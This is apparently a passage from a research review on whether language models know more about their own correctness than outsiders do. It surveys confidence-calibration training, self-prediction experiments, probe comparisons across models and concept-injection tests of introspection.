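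The proof doesn't specify where the model's estimate of p should come from. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 similar-looking questions right. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is to state 60% every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If an internal signal identified every mistake, the model could state 0% for the mistakes and 100% for the other answers, and average 0.60. The reward therefore encourages a model to use any private information it has.

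### Results of reward training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Training therefore rewarded the model for noticing missing evidence, which any careful reader could also do.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

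| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was only about one point lower than with ordinary training. However, the ordinary model's answer probability was slightly better than RLCR's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA. Much of RLCR's advantage there came from putting confidence on the right scale, and a separate model trained on the same kind of grades nearly matched it. On the other datasets, RLCR was better both at calibration and at separating right answers from wrong ones.

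RLCR models also write an analysis of what might be wrong before they state a number. Skipping the analysis at test time raised ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Having the ordinary model write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore mattered much more than the instruction to reflect.

Reinforcement learning is limited in practice because a model learns only from responses it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. They prove that training pushes a model toward or away from a given number in proportion to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states "30%" will therefore be slow to learn when to state it, even if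 doing so would be rewarded.

Qwen3-8B still stated high confidence after RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. This fits the idea that a model's habits of expression can limit which confidence levels it states, even when training rewards accurate ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's label halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's grade. If the model got a question right 60% of the time, for instance, they labeled its right answers 80% and its wrong answers 30%. They also balanced the data so that every label appeared equally often.

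On general reasoning questions outside the training subject, this stage alone reduced ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Compared with RLCR alone, combining the stage with RLCR lowered ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71.

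### Existing access or a new predictor

A study of ten open models suggests that confidence training can do both. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained each model to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. As with P(IK), the estimate came from an added output, not from the model's words. The researchers then tested the models on topics excluded from training.

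They compared each estimate with the probability the model put on the correct option, which was the training target, and with how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option, whether right or wrong. The two quantities differ most when a model is consistently wrong. For example, if it puts 95% of its probability on a wrong option, an accurate estimate should be very low, but one based on consistency would be high.

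On arithmetic, where the held-out topics resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.99 with the probability on the correct option and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the topics differed more, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94, and the model gave far too high an estimate on many questions that it reliably got wrong. Across the models, estimates began to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. The models learned to predict accuracy later, and could do so only on questions close to the training data.

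The part of the learned ability that generalized tracked how consistent the model's own answers were. The labels did not directly measure this consistency, which suggests that training used a signal the model already had. The ability to recognize consistent errors looks more like a new predictor learned for particular subjects. But Yax and colleagues did not test whether another model could have predicted the same consistency from the questions. The training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so the result may not apply to a model that answers and states its confidence in the same response.

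In the Gemma study, a simple classifier used the network's activations from before confidence training to predict which answers were right, with an AUROC of up to 0.84. This was higher than the 0.77 that Gemma's stated confidence reached after training, so the network did not need to learn all of its information about correctness from the confidence labels. However, the classifier may have relied partly on internal representations of how hard the questions looked, so its success isn't proof of privileged access.

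A more direct control would be to teach a model new facts after its confidence training has finished, without any new confidence labels. Researchers could teach it the birthplaces of some obscure engineers and leave out others who look equally obscure. If its confidence rose only for the engineers it had learned about, that confidence would be responding to its current knowledge. A model that had only learned that questions about obscure people are hard would give both groups the same low confidence.

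Researchers could also train a second, equally capable model on the same grades and test whether it predicts the first model's mistakes as accurately as the first model does.

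## Whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can

A model and an outsider are easiest to compare when both predict what the model will do, because researchers can check those predictions without deciding which answers are true. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own responses and trained other models to predict the same responses. The results are relevant to stated confidence because a model that can tell how its answers would vary between attempts has some information about its own uncertainty.

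### The design of the test

In one item, the researchers gave a model the numbers "5 2 2 8 9" and asked for the next one. The sequence has no obvious rule, so different models may continue it differently. In a separate conversation, the researchers quoted the same request and asked whether the model's response to it was even or odd. If the model answers 4 to the original request, the right reply is "even".

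The questions were about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical framing and just continue the sequence. Other properties included the second character of the response, whether the model would choose one of two listed options in a multiple-choice question, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two actions. The models had to reply without writing a chain of thought, so they had to work out their response and its property internally.

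In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model, M1, on about 30,000 of these facts about its own behavior, and a second model, M2, on the same facts. Both models then predicted M1's behavior on six datasets not used in training. The properties they predicted stayed the same, so a model trained to predict the second character of a country's name might be tested on the second character of an animal's name. If both models relied only on patterns in the training examples, M1 should have no consistent advantage.

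### What the models could predict

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common reply to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, averaged over all the properties. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, reached 31.8% after training on the same facts about Llama. In the reverse test, Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, differences in general ability can't explain the advantage.

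More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35% after about 10,000 training examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception to the general pattern, since it predicted itself less than one percentage point better than another model did.

Binder and colleagues' result closest to confidence is about whether a model can predict how its own responses vary. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If the model is well calibrated about itself and is asked repeatedly for the second character of its response, it should answer "a" and "e" in those proportions. Binder and colleagues sampled each model 20 times per prompt and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. On animal sequences, self-prediction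 training reduced Llama's gap from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, whereas training on another model's behavior left a gap of 21.3.

The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, not how likely it was. M1 therefore learned to reproduce its own variability without seeing examples of it. This is evidence that a model can report something like its sampling consistency, using information that the outsider lacked. However, the result was less general for Llama than for GPT-4o, since Llama had no clear calibration advantage on questions about its choice between listed options or its ethical stance.

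In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behavior after training it to predict its own behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. On new prompts where GPT-4o's responses had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching its old behavior.

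### Where self-prediction failed

The models could not predict properties that depended on a long response. When asked about a story they would write, they named the main character no more accurately than the most-common-answer rule did. They also could not predict how long a response would be or whether a movie review they wrote would be positive.

On some questions, the models beat this rule but predicted their own behavior no better than another model did. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Whether a model changes its answer when questioned seems to follow patterns that another model can learn from examples.

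The training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o's score was 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. Its one clear improvement, from 0.26 to 0.41, was in predicting its own tokens, a task that closely resembles the training. It did not become clearly better at coordinating with copies of itself, which also requires predicting its own choices.

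### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 succeeds by self-simulation. If asked for the second character of its response to the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first compute the word it would write, such as "Fuji", and then extract the "u". This would explain why M1's predictions changed along with its behavior, since the same altered network would produce both the response and the prediction. It would also explain the failures on stories and reviews, because a network can't work through hundreds of tokens internally before it writes its first one. The researchers did not examine the networks' internal computations to test this.

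Self-simulation is less impressive than the term "introspection" suggests. M1 only needs to start answering the quoted question and apply a simple operation to the result. It doesn't need a stored description of its habits or any awareness of how it chose the word. Anyone able to run M1 could get the same information by asking it the question directly, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But it does not treat the results as evidence that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

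This objection matters less for stated confidence than for claims about self-awareness. If a model states low confidence because the possible answers it simulates disagree, the statement still reports the model's own uncertainty.

### The similarity objection

A model might also predict itself well only because it resembles itself. Suppose a model predicts any model's behavior by working out what it would do itself in the same situation. It will predict very different models poorly, similar models better and itself best. Llama and GPT-4o came from different developers, so Binder and colleagues' main comparison can't show whether a near-copy of Llama would have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. The changed-behavior test doesn't settle this either, because a model using this method would also predict its current behavior better than its earlier behavior.

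Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The models had no training in self-prediction. For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, the researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

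log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. For the other measure, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the possible replies.

They then calculated how well each model's replies matched every model's direct preferences. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than a near-copy's. The researchers found no such advantage. Replies matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after accounting for similarity, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even on random sequences of words that had no correct answer for the models to agree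 on.

This is a better control than Binder and colleagues used, but the two studies tested different abilities. A model doesn't need to use its own probabilities to judge whether a sentence is good English, because the question is about English. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and direct preferences on grammar never exceeded 0.25. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training, so Song and colleagues' results may show only that released models do not use this information unprompted. The results do not rule out that models can be trained to use it.

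Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took patterns of activity from inside Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models, including closely related ones, to describe what kind of text produces each pattern. Each model received the pattern itself as input. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how closely descriptions of individual features matched reference descriptions, and the second measures how well descriptions of the network's full activations predicted where those patterns occur.

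| Model giving the description | Match with reference descriptions | Prediction of full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access, because the model generally described itself better than a different or larger model could. But the model's close relative, Llama 3 8B, did just as well on both measures. The less similar models also had to learn to translate the activations into their own format, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 63.9 on the first measure when it wasn't trained to do this beforehand. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which close relatives also have.

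Predicting its own behavior better than an unrelated model does is not enough to show that a model has a special faculty for examining itself, because a near-copy may also predict that behavior well. The near-copy may succeed because it computes nearly the same thing when it reads the question. A differently trained model would still lack that information, so self-prediction is not equivalent to reading cues available to any model.

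### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the outsider comparison to more natural behavior in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They used an AI agent to find odd responses and test what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

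The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a specific edit to a prompt would change the model's behavior. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and on questions about each other. After training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no evidence of privileged access. Training improved Qwen3 8B's predictions of its own behavior, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had just the conversation and the question to work from.

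Self-simulation may not help with this task. To judge whether an edit matters, a model would have to work out how often a behavior appears across many responses to each version of the prompt, and these responses can be long. Binder and colleagues' models failed on long responses too. The test also used only two small models, so it gives little evidence about larger ones.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage for self-explanations. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Another model then predicted the first model's judgment of a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, both with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

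(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raised the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, it would deliver 30% of the possible improvement.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same judgment. Self-explanations gave better results in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, they achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. Models that reason before answering can draw on that reasoning in their explanations, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first, also had a small advantage.

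Explanations written by other models helped roughly nine-tenths as much as self-explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on who wrote them. The other models were also at a disadvantage because they had explained their own judgments, not those of the model being predicted. When two doctors reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, one doctor's reasons are a poor guide to the other's next diagnosis. The results show that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but Mayne and colleagues did not compare them with explanations from an outsider that had studied the model's past judgments, as M2 had studied M1's.

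### Single responses and general tendencies

The positive and negative results may differ because some tests involve predicting a single response and others a general tendency. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only slightly better with their own behavior (0.27) than with other models' behavior (0.25). The predictions were at least as accurate when the models were asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave.

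They also repeated Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training on four newer models. Accuracy at predicting single responses rose sharply, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3 30B, but predictions of general tendencies hardly improved. The average correlation between Llama's description of its behavior and its actual behavior was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after.

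Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation they have not tested. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the reply. A tendency across many situations isn't represented in the activations for any one prompt, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

On this account, a model plausibly has privileged access to its confidence in a particular answer, because the network computes the probabilities of possible answers as it reads the question. It probably lacks such access when it makes a general statement such as "I'm usually right about chemistry." Such a statement may also convey little private information, because the same subjects are largely hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's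 accuracy across subjects was specific to that model.

### From behavior to correctness

A model that predicts its own answer perfectly may still fail to predict whether that answer is right. The second character of a response depends only on what the model writes, but whether the response is correct also depends on the world, to which the model has no direct access. Binder and colleagues list correctness among the properties that most of their models failed to predict.

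Self-prediction could still improve stated confidence if stable answers are more often right. Suppose 100 questions look equally hard to an outsider. If asked repeatedly, the model would give nearly the same answer each time to 70 of them, and it gets 63 of those right. Its answers to the other 30 would vary, and it gets nine of those right. An outsider given only the model's overall accuracy, and unable to tell the two groups apart, should state 72% confidence for every answer. The model could state 90% for the stable answers and 30% for the others if it could detect how stable its answers were and had learned how often each kind was right. Both sets of estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but the outsider's would have an AUROC of 0.5 and the model's would have an AUROC of 0.81.

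The model would still state 90% confidence in the seven stable answers that were wrong, because simulating itself again would produce the same mistakes. An outsider who knew the right answers could spot all seven, and so could predict which answers were correct better than the model could, without access to its internal state.

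## Whether a model knows more than an outsider about which answers it gets right

A capable outsider can sometimes judge an answer better than the model that gave it, so a fair test must separate self-knowledge from general ability. It must also account for the fact that many of the same questions are hard for different models. Researchers have run such tests since 2022, mostly on trained estimates and internal activations and very rarely on the confidence that models state in words.

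### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture to check whether P(IK) measured more than a question's general difficulty. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. Model B was trained on one pass through the same dataset, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained P(IK) for each model on trivia questions.

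The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the researchers looked at the test questions that only one of them got right. A alone got 650 right, and B alone got 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model therefore gave higher estimates to the group it could answer, though only by about six percentage points. If both had estimated only a difficulty they shared, they would have given higher estimates to the same group.

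Each model had trained only on its own record, so this comparison did not include an informed outsider. A model trained on A's record might have learned which topics A answered well. The researchers therefore trained each model on each record. The table shows the AUROC of each combination.

| Model trained to make the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
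| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, but A predicted its own success no better than B did. Both models could still have had self-knowledge. If B were a better predictor in general by 0.013, and each model had an advantage of the same size in predicting itself, the two effects would cancel for A and add up for B, giving almost exactly these numbers. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether this happened. The researchers found similar results when they focused on the questions where the models differed.

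### Larger models and a shared predictor

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. Each model answered MMLU questions in its own words, and another model with the answer key graded the responses. The researchers then trained both models to predict both sets of grades, using the probability of "yes" as the confidence. In one version they gave the predictor the response, and in the other they gave it only the question.

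| Predictor and target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicting Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicting Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicting Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicting Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When Qwen could read the responses, it was much better than Llama at telling which of Llama's answers were wrong. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%.

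Hiding the response removes most of this benefit. Given only the question, Llama predicted whether its own answers were correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama's were correct with 78.2%. For Qwen's answers, Qwen reached 83.1% and Llama 82.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The AUROCs are slightly more compatible with self-knowledge. The advantage of predicting oneself averaged about 0.01 across the two models, close to the figure for the 2022 pair. For two pairs of smaller models in the same paper, it averaged 0.005 and 0.009. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence of self-knowledge, but the study can't rule out an effect as small as the one in 2022.

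Fine-tuning might have hidden self-knowledge that the models had beforehand, so the researchers also tested five smaller models without training them. Each judged whether it and the other four had answered correctly. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but it did worse on its own answers than on any other model's.

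If self-knowledge contributes so little, one model should be able to learn to predict which answers many others get right. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, with each example naming the model that answered. The resulting "general correctness model" had an AUROC on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on a single model's record. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's own results better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on those results (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835).

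The shared predictor was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as any one of the separate predictors, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. Its performance on models outside its training data is stronger evidence that the skill is general. On Phi-3-mini, one such model, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record reached 0.853.

It adapted less well to a new set of questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

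Its predictions relied partly on how the answers were worded. They were less accurate when the researchers replaced each response with only the letter of the chosen option, which removed the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". A model's uncertainty may affect its wording, and an outsider can use that wording too. So even if an outsider who has read the response predicts whether it is correct as well as the model does, the model may still have had private information when it wrote the response.

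### Testing where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such ties can occur even if every model has private information, because models succeed and fail together on most questions. Suppose Gemma has a private signal of whether it remembers a fact. Since Llama usually succeeds or fails on the same questions, Gemma can predict Llama's results fairly well by predicting its own. Neither model then has much advantage over the other in predicting its own results, as in the 100-question example earlier.

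Their experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. For Llama, for example, the researchers recorded which questions it answered correctly. They then ran Llama on each question, saved its activations at the last token before the answer, and trained a probe to predict from those activations whether the answer would be correct. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict Llama's success from a different model's activations on the same questions. If Llama's activations contain private information about whether it will succeed, the probe trained on them should be more accurate.

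The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Across all questions, no model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness in mathematics, and only Gemma had one on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting which answers the other two models got right, so its advantage might come from better representations of the questions instead of self-knowledge.

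The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have learned to detect the outside model's success and predict the opposite.

On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions than the best outside model's in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The paper puts the advantage at about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

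(own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC).

The underlying gains were small. In a later comparison that added Qwen3-32B as a possible outsider, the nine gains ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and two were no longer statistically significant. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC, averaged over layers, of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50 from the best outsider's. At the best layers, the scores were about 0.56 and 0.48. Even probes using Gemma's own activations barely predicted which of these questions it would get right.

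There was no advantage in mathematics. Outside models' activations predicted success about as well as the model's own, and sometimes better.

### Memory and mathematics

The factual advantage also varied by layer. It was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the private information reflects memory retrieval. Early layers mostly encode the words of the question, which are available to any model, while later layers show whether this model has retrieved the fact. On their account, difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which is also available to any model.

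Another test fits the idea that familiarity matters for factual questions. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. Probes on a model's activations for these lists retained between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, but performed at chance on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems. The factual signal may still be unavailable to an outsider, because a name's familiarity can differ between models trained on different texts.

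The probes behind the mathematical result used activations from the end of the question, before the model began writing its solution. They would miss any private information the model acquired while solving the problem, for instance if two possible next steps had nearly equal probabilities. The result therefore concerns whether a model can predict its success before it starts, not the confidence it states after finishing.

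Still, on math problems, much of what a model's behavior reveals seems to reflect how hard the problem is for models in general. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, sampled several answers to competition problems from one model and measured how much the answers varied. They compared this variation with the share of other models that failed the problem, and found an average correlation of about 0.51 on each of two problem sets, and 0.44 when they included only problems that the first model had answered correctly. So even when a model reports how unstable its own answers are, an outsider might be able to infer much of the same information from the problem's difficulty.

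### Objections to the disagreement test

Questions on which models differ may also differ from other questions in ways that favor a model's own probe. For example, many are at the edge of what a model knows, where its activations may be unusual. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this should harm all probes equally, but the outside probes were harmed more.

The reported numbers support this reply only modestly. On TriviaQA, they imply that the AUROC of Gemma's own probe fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on those where the models disagreed, while the AUROC of the best outside probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50. Both AUROCs fell by more than 0.2, and the gap between them grew by less than 0.02.

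The selection of questions may also put the outsider at a disadvantage. Across all questions, a probe on Gemma's activations learns that when Gemma gets a question right, Llama usually does too. But where the models disagree, Llama is always wrong when Gemma is right, so Gemma's private signal leads the probe to the wrong prediction. Llama's own probe can therefore do better even if Llama's activations contain no private information about Llama.

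A gap produced in this way would still require at least one model to have private information, since Gemma's signal has to be specific to Gemma, but it would exaggerate how much a given model knows about itself. Some of the outside probes appear to have scored slightly below 0.5, as this explanation would predict. A fairer comparison would use a third model as the outsider and would not use that model's results to select the questions.

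The 2022 comparison of average P(IK) values avoids this problem because it uses the same model's estimates on two groups of questions. It doesn't include an outsider who has studied the model's record, but it supports the same conclusion. Together, the two studies make it likely that models have some private information about which facts they know, though probably not much.

### From activations to words

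A probe can find information that a model doesn't use when it answers a question about itself. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, demonstrated this with a task unrelated to correctness. They altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

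The same gap could exist for correctness. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on graded answers and never asked the models how confident they were. Three of their four models had seven to nine billion parameters. Cacioli notes that instruction-trained models of about this size state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence that varies so little can't convey much private information, even if the activations contain a lot of it.

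No published study seems to have run the disagreement test on stated confidence itself. Moran and Whiting found a related negative result with models' yes-or-no judgments of whether they could solve a problem they had not yet attempted. These judgments were about as informative about other models as about the model that gave them, but they were not ratings of a finished answer.

The closest study of confidence in finished answers gives more support for self-knowledge. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected stated confidence from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks ranging from exam questions to software tasks. To control for difficulty, they grouped the questions by how many of the other three models had solved them and compared each model's confidence in its right and wrong answers within each group.

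The average AUROC of stated confidence fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. On olympiad problems it fell from 0.85 to 0.75, so difficulty explained more there, but on a harder version of MMLU it hardly changed. These models' stated confidence is therefore more than an estimate of how many other models would succeed. However, the results of three models divide questions into only four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ in ways an outsider would notice.

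The models also gave their confidence after writing a solution and reflecting on it, and an outsider who read the same solution could find a gap in the argument or a step that failed. Zhang and colleagues did not ask a different model to judge the same answers. On three kinds of agent task, however, they had a fresh copy of the same model read the full record of the original's actions and judge whether it had succeeded. The copy's average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the confidence the original had stated at the end of the task. Most of the useful information was evidently available to a reader of the record, although a copy of the same network might also recompute some signals that an outsider would not have.

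Their main method estimates confidence by looking up how often a model was right on similar earlier tasks when it had stated similar confidence. Using another model's record for the lookup lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. Each model therefore has its own failure patterns, but this isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outsider could consult the same model's record.

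Singh and colleagues give another reason to include an outsider given the same text. Simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well as the models in two earlier experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In those experiments, the models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations.

A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence with the predictions of an equally informed outsider, who would read the same answers with any confidence statements removed. Researchers would score both only on questions that a separate panel of models found equally hard. If the memory-retrieval account is right and models can put the retrieval signal into words, the model should predict its own correctness better than the outsider does on factual questions, particularly obscure ones, and little or no better on mathematics.

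## Whether models can report internal states that experimenters have altered

A model may predict its own success better than an outsider does only because the outsider missed a cue in the text. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by altering the network's activations while leaving the text unchanged, because someone who saw only the prompt would have to guess whether the activations had been altered.

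Adding the activation pattern for "bread" tends to make a model talk about bread, whether or not it detects the change. A good experiment has to distinguish a report of the change from the change's direct effect on the model's output.

### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether nine Claude models could report concepts injected into their activations. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations while the model read this question and wrote its reply.

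A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, said it noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before using the word for that concept. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer. Anyone reading the reply could have inferred the injection from that out-of-place word.

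Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A claim to have noticed something was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there was none. If half of all trials contained an injection and every failure was a denial, 44% of denials would be wrong.

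Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. To check whether the vectors just made the model say "yes" to everything, he asked unrelated questions whose answer was obviously "no", and the vectors did not produce more "yes" answers. To check whether the model claimed an injection only as an excuse to talk about a concept such as bread, he let it discuss any concept after answering "no", and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors worked less well, producing reports in 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength. When Lindsey removed the explanation from the prompt and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

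Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a model's judgment about its own answer. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before that point in the conversation, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the same vector after the word had no such effect. The model's response seems to have depended on its earlier activations, which carry information about what it was likely to say, as well as on the text.

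### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable replies and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B at its best layer were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

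The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" accounted for 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, as if they had detected a disturbance and then invented its content. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the injected concept. This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11, so the visible word mostly helped the model guess the concept.

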